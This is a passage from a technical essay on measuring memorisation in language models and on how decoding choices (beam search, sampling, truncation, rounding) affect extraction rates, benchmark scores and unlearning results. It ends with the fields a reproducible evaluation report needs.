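The researchers applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each prompt had 50 tokens, and the model had to reproduce the next 10 or the next 50:

| Measurement | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy matches on training text | 7.54% | 0.74% |
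| False-positive rate from controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability to beat at a 0.1% false-positive rate (k = 40) | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above it, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token matches, the model reproduces unseen passages about a quarter as often as training passages, so predictability alone could account for about 24% of the apparent extraction rate (1.84/7.54). A study without controls would count all the matches as memorisation. The 24% is not the share of matches wrongly identified as training text, because all 5,000 candidates were in the training data.

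At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate is close to zero. The only control that matched turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

The last two rows use extraction probabilities instead of greedy matches. Ten-token passages are so easy to predict that one needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls. For 50-token passages, a probability of only about one in 110,000 is enough. Longer passages give fewer matches but stronger evidence, and testing with them detects more than twice as much memorisation at the same false-positive rate.

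Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 0.001 for 50-token passages is therefore cautious for these articles, because it is more than 100 times the level the controls require. The same threshold would be far too low for 10-token passages.

The researchers also checked the controls by hand and found that 12 of the 5,000 contained older text. Removing those 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the test allows, about 0.02%. At that false-positive rate, the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, so one bad control can hide most of the memorisation.

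### Thresholds for individual books

An evaluator may want to know how much of one particular book a model has memorised. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and compared each with a newer book by the same author. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books and used the newer book's highest score, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold:

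| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the older book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One passage |

Quotations from older sources were removed before the thresholds were set. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model knows well.

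These thresholds are tiny because 50 tokens of new prose are very hard to predict exactly. A probability of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.29 per token, and 10⁻²¹ to about 0.38, compared with 0.87 for a threshold of 0.001.

The book comparison doesn't provide a false-positive rate, since the passages overlap and each test has only one control book. If the model knew neither book, the older one's best passage would still score higher than the newer one's about half the time, so the single passage from *Killer Instinct* is weak evidence. Chance is very unlikely to explain why two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* is above the threshold, unless the newer book is a poor match. Even if the threshold were raised 100,000-fold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* would still be above it.

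Some researchers argue that reproducing text is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can also complete text that wasn't in their training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that these researchers didn't remove close copies of training text from their supposedly unseen examples. A model that completes a familiar quotation may have learned it from one of those copies.

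A good control doesn't always exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an evaluator would have to use other recent mysteries and state that they match less closely.

### Lucky hits in tests of ability

A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, and beam search can make one more likely because it doesn't repeat outputs. Suppose a question has 30 possible answers and the search returns 20 different ones. If those 20 were chosen at random, they would include the right answer two-thirds of the time. Twenty independent random guesses would include it only 49% of the time.

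One control is to check each list of outputs against the answer to a different question of the same type. If the lists contain the other question's answer 40% of the time, a 45% hit rate on the right answers is weak evidence of skill. This control doesn't detect memorised solutions, so the evaluator also needs new problems of similar difficulty, written after the model's training data ended.

### Memorised but out of reach

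A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ may be far more probable than unseen text, but nobody will obtain it by sampling. If a passage has a small probability p, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Here that is 3 × 10²¹ draws, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 draws per second.

The researchers therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if it scores above the matched threshold and a fixed procedure can produce it within a stated budget with a stated probability, such as 95%. They give 100,000 draws as an example of a realistic budget, for which a 95% chance of producing the passage requires a probability of at least 0.00003 per draw.

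Most of what Llama 3.1 70B has memorised from *The Da Vinci Code* is beyond that budget. These are the shares of the book that each measurement covers:

| Measurement | Exact text | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Above the matched threshold | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Reachable within 100,000 draws | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Found by beam search | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Found by beam search but not reachable within 100,000 draws | 1.8% | 2.3% |

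Allowing edits should never lower the true coverage. The near-verbatim figure (51.5%) is lower than the verbatim figure (68.5%) because it comes from a search, which misses many improbable passages that teacher-forced scoring can measure.

### When a search finds what sampling rarely shows

The last row of the table makes it hard to say anything simple about risk. One beam search takes about as much compute as 20 draws, yet it finds passages that would probably not appear in 100,000 draws. It also misses passages that sampling would find, so neither method can replace the other.

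The risk that ordinary users will see a memorized passage depends on the passage's probability and on how often people enter a suitable prompt. If a passage has a probability of 0.00001 and 1,000 people enter the 50 tokens that precede it, the chance that any of them will see it is 1%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* suggests that the practical risk may be fairly limited if reproducing a work once takes thousands of prompts.

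Someone determined to get the text out of an open-weight model can run a search instead of sampling. They still need the right prompt for each passage and have to choose among up to 800 outputs without the original to compare them with. Choosing the most probable one often works. In *The Da Vinci Code*, the most probable outputs alone gave near copies covering 13.6% of the book, compared with 17.1% for all 800 outputs. It is unclear whether this choice works as well for passages that sampling would miss.

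The evaluator should therefore estimate separately the risk that sampling produces the text and the risk that a search finds it. If users can only sample from a hosted model, its sampling probabilities matter most. If anyone can download the weights, the search risk also matters. Text found by such a search counts as extractable under the researchers' definition, which includes any decoding procedure that uses an amount of compute comparable to the sampling budget.

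The distinction may matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. It's unclear how a court would apply that test to a passage that takes 100,000 draws to sample but only one beam search to find.

### Why a miss proves little

A search can miss an output for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. The beam may have been too narrow and dropped the right partial output at one difficult token, or top-k truncation may have excluded one of the output's tokens. The prompt may also have been too short, since 800-token prompts revealed far more memorised text from *Beloved* than 50-token prompts did.

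A miss on the conformal test is also inconclusive. If a passage scores below the threshold, the evaluator makes no claim about it, because the model may have memorised it in a way that another prompt would reveal.

A fixed-length search of width B keeps every output with a probability above 1/(B + 1), so a miss at width 20 means that no single matching output has a probability above 4.8%. To rule out every matching output with a probability of 0.1% or more, the evaluator would need a width of 1,000. Even then, many less probable matches could have a combined probability above 0.1%.

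### Making a negative result stronger

The upper bound that Cooper and colleagues calculate from the discarded probability can strengthen a negative result. If the search finds no near copies and the bound is 0.0004, the evaluator can conclude that the passage is below the 0.001 threshold for this prompt and truncation.

The bound is often too high, partly because a limit of five edits means that any partial output of up to five tokens could still become a near copy. All the probability the beam drops in the first five steps therefore counts in full toward the bound. This can be most of the probability if the passage begins with words that are hard to predict. A wider beam in those steps would lower the bound.

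Search is good at proving that a model can produce something, but sampling can often give a better upper limit on how likely the model is to produce it. If 2,995 draws produce no near copy, the evaluator can be 95% confident that near copies have a total probability below 0.001, however many there are. The same method works for correct solutions to a problem, if the evaluator can recognise them.

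Neither limit applies to other prompts or reveals a mistake in the evaluator's own program, such as a wrong end token. To check for such mistakes, the evaluator can search for planted targets, which are texts the model should be able to produce. For example, the evaluator can train a copy of the model further on random strings, often called canaries, and then search for them with the same settings. If the search finds all of 59 randomly chosen planted strings, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of strings like them.

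The planted strings need to be about as hard to recover as the real targets. A string that appeared 100 times in the training data is probably easier to recover than a passage that appeared once. The evaluator can plant strings with different numbers of repetitions and compare the recovery rates.

Known memorised passages can serve the same purpose without further training, as in the *Winnie the Pooh* comparison with teacher-forced scoring. For a test of ability, the evaluator can try the search on problems that the model solves in a small share of random samples. If the search misses most of those solutions, its failure on harder problems is weak evidence about the model's ability.

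### Near-ties and rounding

Rounding can also cause a miss. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20, so the program has to break a tie that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic. Processing the same text differently can change the rounding and reverse the order of two tokens.

This problem came up in the work on the matched-control test, during an attempt to reproduce the Gretzky result. The original program scored each target in a single pass and stopped searching for a prompt as soon as every target token ranked first. In 11 of 16 runs, it reported success with a prompt that failed to produce the target when the model generated text one token at a time. Because the search stopped at the first success, the target tokens were often only just ahead of the alternatives. A small numerical difference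 was then enough to change one token, and the rest of the text diverged.

Ordinary memorised passages usually have larger margins, but any result close to a threshold can change in this way. An evaluator can repeat part of the search with a different batch size or more precise arithmetic and count how many items switch between hit and miss. If three of 500 items switch, a difference of two items between models is too small to interpret.

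An output found in only one run is still a hit if the evaluator scores it again and confirms its probability.

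## Reporting the decoding procedure

Changing only the decoding procedure can move a benchmark score by more than 25 points and reverse the ranking of two models. A score published without its decoding procedure is therefore hard to interpret, whether it comes from beam search or an ordinary benchmark run.

### How far decoding alone moves a score

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 on seven benchmarks. They repeated the sampled tests at least 16 times and averaged the scores. These are some of the results for GSM8K and for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved, and the sampled ones are averages of 128 runs:

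| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |

Greedy decoding scores higher than sampling in every pair, but by very different amounts. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B leads Yi-1.5-6B by ten points with greedy decoding but trails it by four with sampling. On GSM8K, Yi-1.5-34B beats GPT-4-Turbo only with greedy decoding.

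Scores changed much less on tests with short or multiple-choice answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which consists largely of simple open-ended requests, sampling gave slightly higher scores for six of the seven models in the main comparison. A single sampled run can also score far from the average. The best and worst of Yi-1.5-9B's 128 HumanEval runs were 27.5 points apart.

A greedy answer can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In one GSM8K problem, ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and the question is how many a child can miss before the cost per class attended goes above $10. The answer is 4, since six classes would cost $10 each. Qwen2-7B answered correctly with greedy decoding but incorrectly in 89% of 128 samples. Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding, but the greedy solution reached 4 by invalid reasoning. It calculated a price of $6 per class,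 subtracted 6 from 10 and gave the result as a number of classes. The samples probably give a better idea of how well the model understands the problem.

The same researchers also let Llama-3-8B make up to 128 attempts and chose the best one, either with one of two reward models (models trained to rate answers) or with the answer key. This gives one model four very different scores on each benchmark:

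| How the evaluator obtained the answer | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample, on average | 64.4 | 31.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 67.6 | 58.5 |
| Many samples, chosen by a reward model | 84.2 to 85.7 | 60.4 to 62.2 |
| Many samples, chosen by the answer key | 98.3 | 92.1 |

Greedy decoding overstates what this model achieves in a typical sample and understates what it can achieve with many attempts and a good way to choose among them. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) emphasise the understatement in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that deterministic evaluation underestimates both a model's capability and its fragility, meaning how easily it fails when a task is reworded.

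In one test, 17 models did four language-understanding tasks in the original wording and in three altered versions. The researchers divided each model's average accuracy on the altered versions by its accuracy on the original. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling.

The comparison favours sampling because it sets one greedy answer against a majority vote of ten samples. Some of the gain may come from voting, which a user who asks once doesn't get. The ratio can also mislead, since a model that falls from 90% to 72% has a ratio of 0.80, while one that falls from 80% to 70% has a better ratio, 0.875, but is less accurate on both versions. The results support reporting more than one decoding procedure, but they don't show that a single random sample is more robust than a greedy answer.

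### A beam search without a width

Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *RCScore*, compared greedy decoding with what they call beam search. They tested ten open models on four reasoning benchmarks, including the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and averaged each score over four phrasings of the instruction. One model behaved very differently from the rest:

| Model | AIME, greedy | AIME, "beam search" | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, "beam search" |
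|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 3.3 | 22.5 | 52.6 | 72.1 |
| Average of the other nine | 16.3 | 13.6 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| Average of all ten | 15.0 | 14.5 | 61.1 | 62.1 |

On MATH-500, the ten-model average is higher with beam search, but without Gemma 3-12B it is higher with greedy decoding. The greedy result for that model looks suspicious, because the much smaller Gemma 3-4B did better on both benchmarks. Gemma 3-12B may have got stuck in loops until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

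The other procedure is also unclear. Jang and colleagues report a temperature of 1, a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 0.9 for their beam search, but no beam width. Those three settings normally describe random sampling, and if the beam width was 1, the procedure was random sampling. The experiment shows that decoding can change a score a great deal, but it provides little evidence about beam search.

The study's main subject was the phrasing of the instruction, which also had a large effect. Under the "beam search" settings, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30.0% of the AIME problems when the instruction was a plain statement and 13.3% when it was an exclamation. The difference is five problems out of 30, so part of it may be chance.

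### Forgotten facts that return

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private information. Evaluators usually test it with greedy decoding. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, used sampling instead. They asked a small Llama model questions about invented authors and drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1, without top-p truncation. From these they estimated how often at least one of several answers would give the supposedly forgotten fact, with a separate model judging the answers:

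| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| After unlearning with RULE, the paper's own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all such methods fail to make a model forget. This conclusion calls for more caution, because the model in the last row, which never saw the facts, still answers 62.2% of the questions correctly within 128 attempts, presumably through lucky guesses or lenient judging. NPO scores 12 points above that level, which suggests that some knowledge remains. BLUR-NPO scores below it, so its rise from 10.9% to 55.2% is not evidence that knowledge remains.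 The model trained with RULE answers correctly far less often than a model without the knowledge would, so it may have learned to avoid those answers without forgetting the facts.

With top-p truncation at p = 0.2, however, the leakage figures hardly rose with the number of answers, even at temperature 1. An evaluator who used only that setting could have concluded that sampling more answers reveals no additional leakage. Safety results obtained under one decoding setting may not hold under another.

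### The fields a report needs

With the following information, another evaluator can repeat a search and judge what it measured:

| Field | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision and, for a hosted model, provider and date | The provider may have changed or compressed the model since the test |
| Software | Library and version, or the code itself | Two programs may run different versions of beam search |
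| Prompt | The exact text, including special tokens and any chat template | A small change in wording may explain a difference between models |
| Beam width | B | Readers can't tell a search from greedy decoding or sampling |
| Top-k truncation | k, and whether the program renormalises | Readers can't tell whether a probability is the model's own or an inflated one |
| Top-p truncation | p, or "off" | Readers may blame the model for missing an output that truncation had excluded |
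| Temperature | The value, and whether it applies before or after top-p | A rerun may use a different distribution |
| Other adjustments | Repetition penalties and forbidden tokens | A penalty may block text that has to repeat itself |
| Scorer | The model's own probability, or the name of a separate judge | The model gets credit for the judge's work |
| Length normalisation | The formula, the exponent and which tokens count | A rerun may rank a different output first |
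| Stopping rule | The rule and the maximum length | An early stop may look like a failure to find an answer |
| Outputs returned | The best one, all B, or more | A match in 700th place may look like the model's first answer |
| Success criterion | How close a match must be, or how the evaluator checked answers | Two extraction rates may count different things |
| Budget | Samples or tokens per item | A search may seem better than sampling only because it used more computation |
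| Controls | What they were and how they scored | Predictable text may pass for memorised text |
| Configurations tried | All of them, and how the evaluator chose one | A lucky result may look typical |

"Default settings" is not a useful entry, because defaults differ between programs and versions. Settings are also easy to omit. For example, the setup section of *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* gives the temperature and p for sampling but no value for k.

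Repetition penalties can change accuracy, but they are easy to overlook because they seem to affect only style. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did best on GSM8K with a setting that slightly encouraged repetition, and that stronger penalties lowered its score. They point out that solving a mathematics problem often requires repeating its numbers and conditions.

A report that leaves out the configurations tried can exaggerate a result even if every other field is correct. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good sampling settings on HumanEval, runs each once and reports the best. Qwen2-7B's score had a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs, so the best of ten scores would be about seven points above the average by luck alone. A deterministic search doesn't vary between runs, but trying ten beam widths on the same few problems still gives ten chances of a lucky score.

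The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. To keep tuning separate from final results, it suggests as a rule of thumb using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, but notes that the absolute number of items is typically what matters. This split is difficult with a small benchmark. A quarter of HumanEval is 41 problems, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

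### A specimen report

Here is an invented report on a memorisation test:

> This test estimated how much text from novels Model M, an 8-billion-parameter base model, reproduces. It used the 3 March version in bfloat16 and one random 100-token passage from each of 1,000 novels in the training data. Each prompt consisted of the start-of-text token and the first 50 tokens of the passage, with no chat template. A beam search with beam width 20 and top-k 40 generated the next 50 tokens. The program renormalised the 40 probabilities at every step and ranked partial outputs by total log probability after truncation. Temperature was 1, and top-p, length normalisation and repetition penalties were off. The program discarded candidates that ended before 50 tokens, skipped the last pruning and returned up to 800 outputs. A passage counted as extractable if outputs within five token edits of the original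 (Levenshtein distance) had a total probability of at least 0.001. The search found 82 extractable passages, or 8.2% (95% confidence interval: 6.5% to 9.9%), which is a minimum for this sample with 50-token prompts and these decoding settings. Teacher-forced scoring found that the exact text alone reached the threshold for 51 of them. The same search found no extractable passages in a control set of 1,000 novels of similar genres, all written after the training data ended, so the false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%. The evaluators chose the beam width before the main test, using 200 passages from other novels. Widths of 10, 20 and 40 found 14, 16 and 16 extractable passages, and they tried no other configurations. Repeating 200 searches from the main test with a different batch size changed one result. The main and control searches processed about 2.1 million tokens. The attached files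 contain the code, the library versions, every setting and the log probability of each output, but no text from the novels.

This shows that 31 of the 82 passages count only because the test accepts near copies, and that a wider beam would probably add little. Readers who object to the threshold can apply a different one to the attached probabilities without rerunning the model.

For a test of problem-solving, the report would give the success criterion by explaining how the evaluator checked the answers. If a separate model ranked the reasoning steps, the report would also need that model's name and version, the prompt it received and the number of candidates it compared.

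It also helps to know how closely a second run should agree. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards: bit-for-bit identical outputs, the same distribution of outputs, and the same meaning. For the specimen, the first would be too strict because another processor may round differently, and the third would be too loose because the test is about exact wording. A reasonable standard would be nearly the same set of extractable passages, with small differences in the log probabilities. For a sampled benchmark, the same distribution of outputs is a better standard, and the evaluator should report how much the score varies between runs.

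### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance already asks for some of these fields, though it is written mostly for sampling. The International Network tells evaluators to document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k. It also asks for the reasoning effort, the provider and anything known about how the provider runs the model, since providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One possible cause is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory.

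Those three sampling parameters are not enough to describe a beam search. *RCScore* reports all three but not the beam width. Under the same guidance, evaluators should also keep the code version and all relevant protocol settings with their logs. This would cover the beam width, the length exponent and the stopping rule, but only if the evaluator realises they are relevant.

The International Network's document builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft, AI 800-2, came out for public comment in January 2026 and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Following it would be voluntary. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the teams recorded their prompts and test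 parameters, such as whether they set the temperature to zero.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a more general requirement. The International Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without reporting the decoding settings, but a requirement this general doesn't specify which settings to report.

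AISI's public summary of its elicitation checklist is also general. It includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and using consistent formats, but no decoding settings. AISI's researchers report negative results to each other, which helps with the last field in the table.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators should at least describe the model or system tested "and its settings". Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) objected to similarly broad wording in 2024 US draft guidance, which asked developers for a methodological description detailed enough to reproduce an evaluation. It argued that developers could interpret this differently and unintentionally leave out essential details, and recommended listing the required elements, including inference parameters. A list is even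 more important for beam search, because many evaluators don't know that the length exponent or the stopping rule can change the result.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

Published results usually contain much less than any of this guidance asks for. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, that minimum was only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of combinations and the token limit for 95.6%.

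For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside evaluators' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers' entries filled 0.0%. The database draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and contributed results, so a temperature that a developer gave in a long technical report may be missing from it. Even so, someone comparing scores in the places where people usually look for them would rarely find the temperature.

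Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Decoding settings may explain some of these differences, as may prompts, model versions or chance, but nobody can tell which without the missing fields. Only 1.8% of the pairs in the database had results from more than one party, so most scores can't be checked against another party's result.

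In the conference talk *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation*, Chlebus (2026) similarly complains that model releases rarely share the prompts, scoring rules and inference parameters behind their numbers. The seven releases in the talk each reported between 15 and 82 benchmarks. Chlebus also promotes an evaluation tool in the talk, but the complaint is consistent with the database figures.

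Reuel and colleagues compared their documentation system with 15 others, including model cards and the STREAM reporting standard. They found that no earlier scheme combined a reporting framework, the data from each run and a description of the benchmark. Their own minimum requirements would not be enough for a beam search, because a report could meet them without giving the beam width.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

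Some details could help people misuse a model. This is a serious concern when a particular prompt or setting reliably produces dangerous material, and an evaluator may be right to withhold that detail. Most other details are far less sensitive. A beam width or length exponent is an ordinary software setting, and anyone who can change the temperature can try a dozen values in an afternoon. An evaluator can publish the general procedure, keep dangerous prompts and outputs private, and show the full record to a regulator or an independent auditor. Because the public can't check the withheld part, the report should state what it leaves out and who has seen it.

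A generation library can have dozens of settings, but evaluators don't need to list them by hand, because a program can save every value it used, including the defaults, in a file with the results. The written report then needs only the settings that define the measurement, which take little space, as the second paragraph of the specimen shows. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that they have to fill in by hand, so their system collects much of the information automatically and accepts incomplete records. This seems sensible, as long as empty fields stay visible and readers don't mistake them for defaults.

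Evaluators of closed models can't report what the provider hides, but they can give the model's exact name, the date, every setting they sent and every setting they know they couldn't control. Marking a setting "unknown" is useful because readers then know that two tests may have differed. Some providers also return information that helps users track changes in the system behind a model, such as OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field, which Joshi and colleagues mention. Where nothing similar exists, evaluators can run the same small set of items at the beginning and end of the test.

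Such a check matters even at temperature zero. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs that should have been deterministic. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores to see whether a provider is serving a degraded model. But if the developer doesn't report the temperature or token limit, a mismatch may only mean that the tests used different settings.

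The last objection is that everyone could use one fixed setting, which would make scores easier to compare and make it harder to choose a flattering one. Some benchmarks already have such conventions. Song and colleagues note that evaluators use greedy decoding for GSM8K and pass@k for HumanEval.

A single standard for all models would be harder to apply because some interfaces, such as those for the newer Claude models, don't allow greedy decoding. A fixed setting can also favour some models over others, as the reversed rankings on HumanEval show. The International Network says evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but how strictly they standardise the way outputs are generated should depend on whether they want to compare models under equal conditions or find out what each can do.

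Evaluators can meet both aims by running each model once with a fixed decoding setting and once with a setting chosen on separate items, then publishing both scores. A large gap between the scores is useful information. If greedy decoding were the only standard, Gemma 3-12B would have an AIME score of 3.3%, and readers would have no reason to suspect that it could reach 22.5%.
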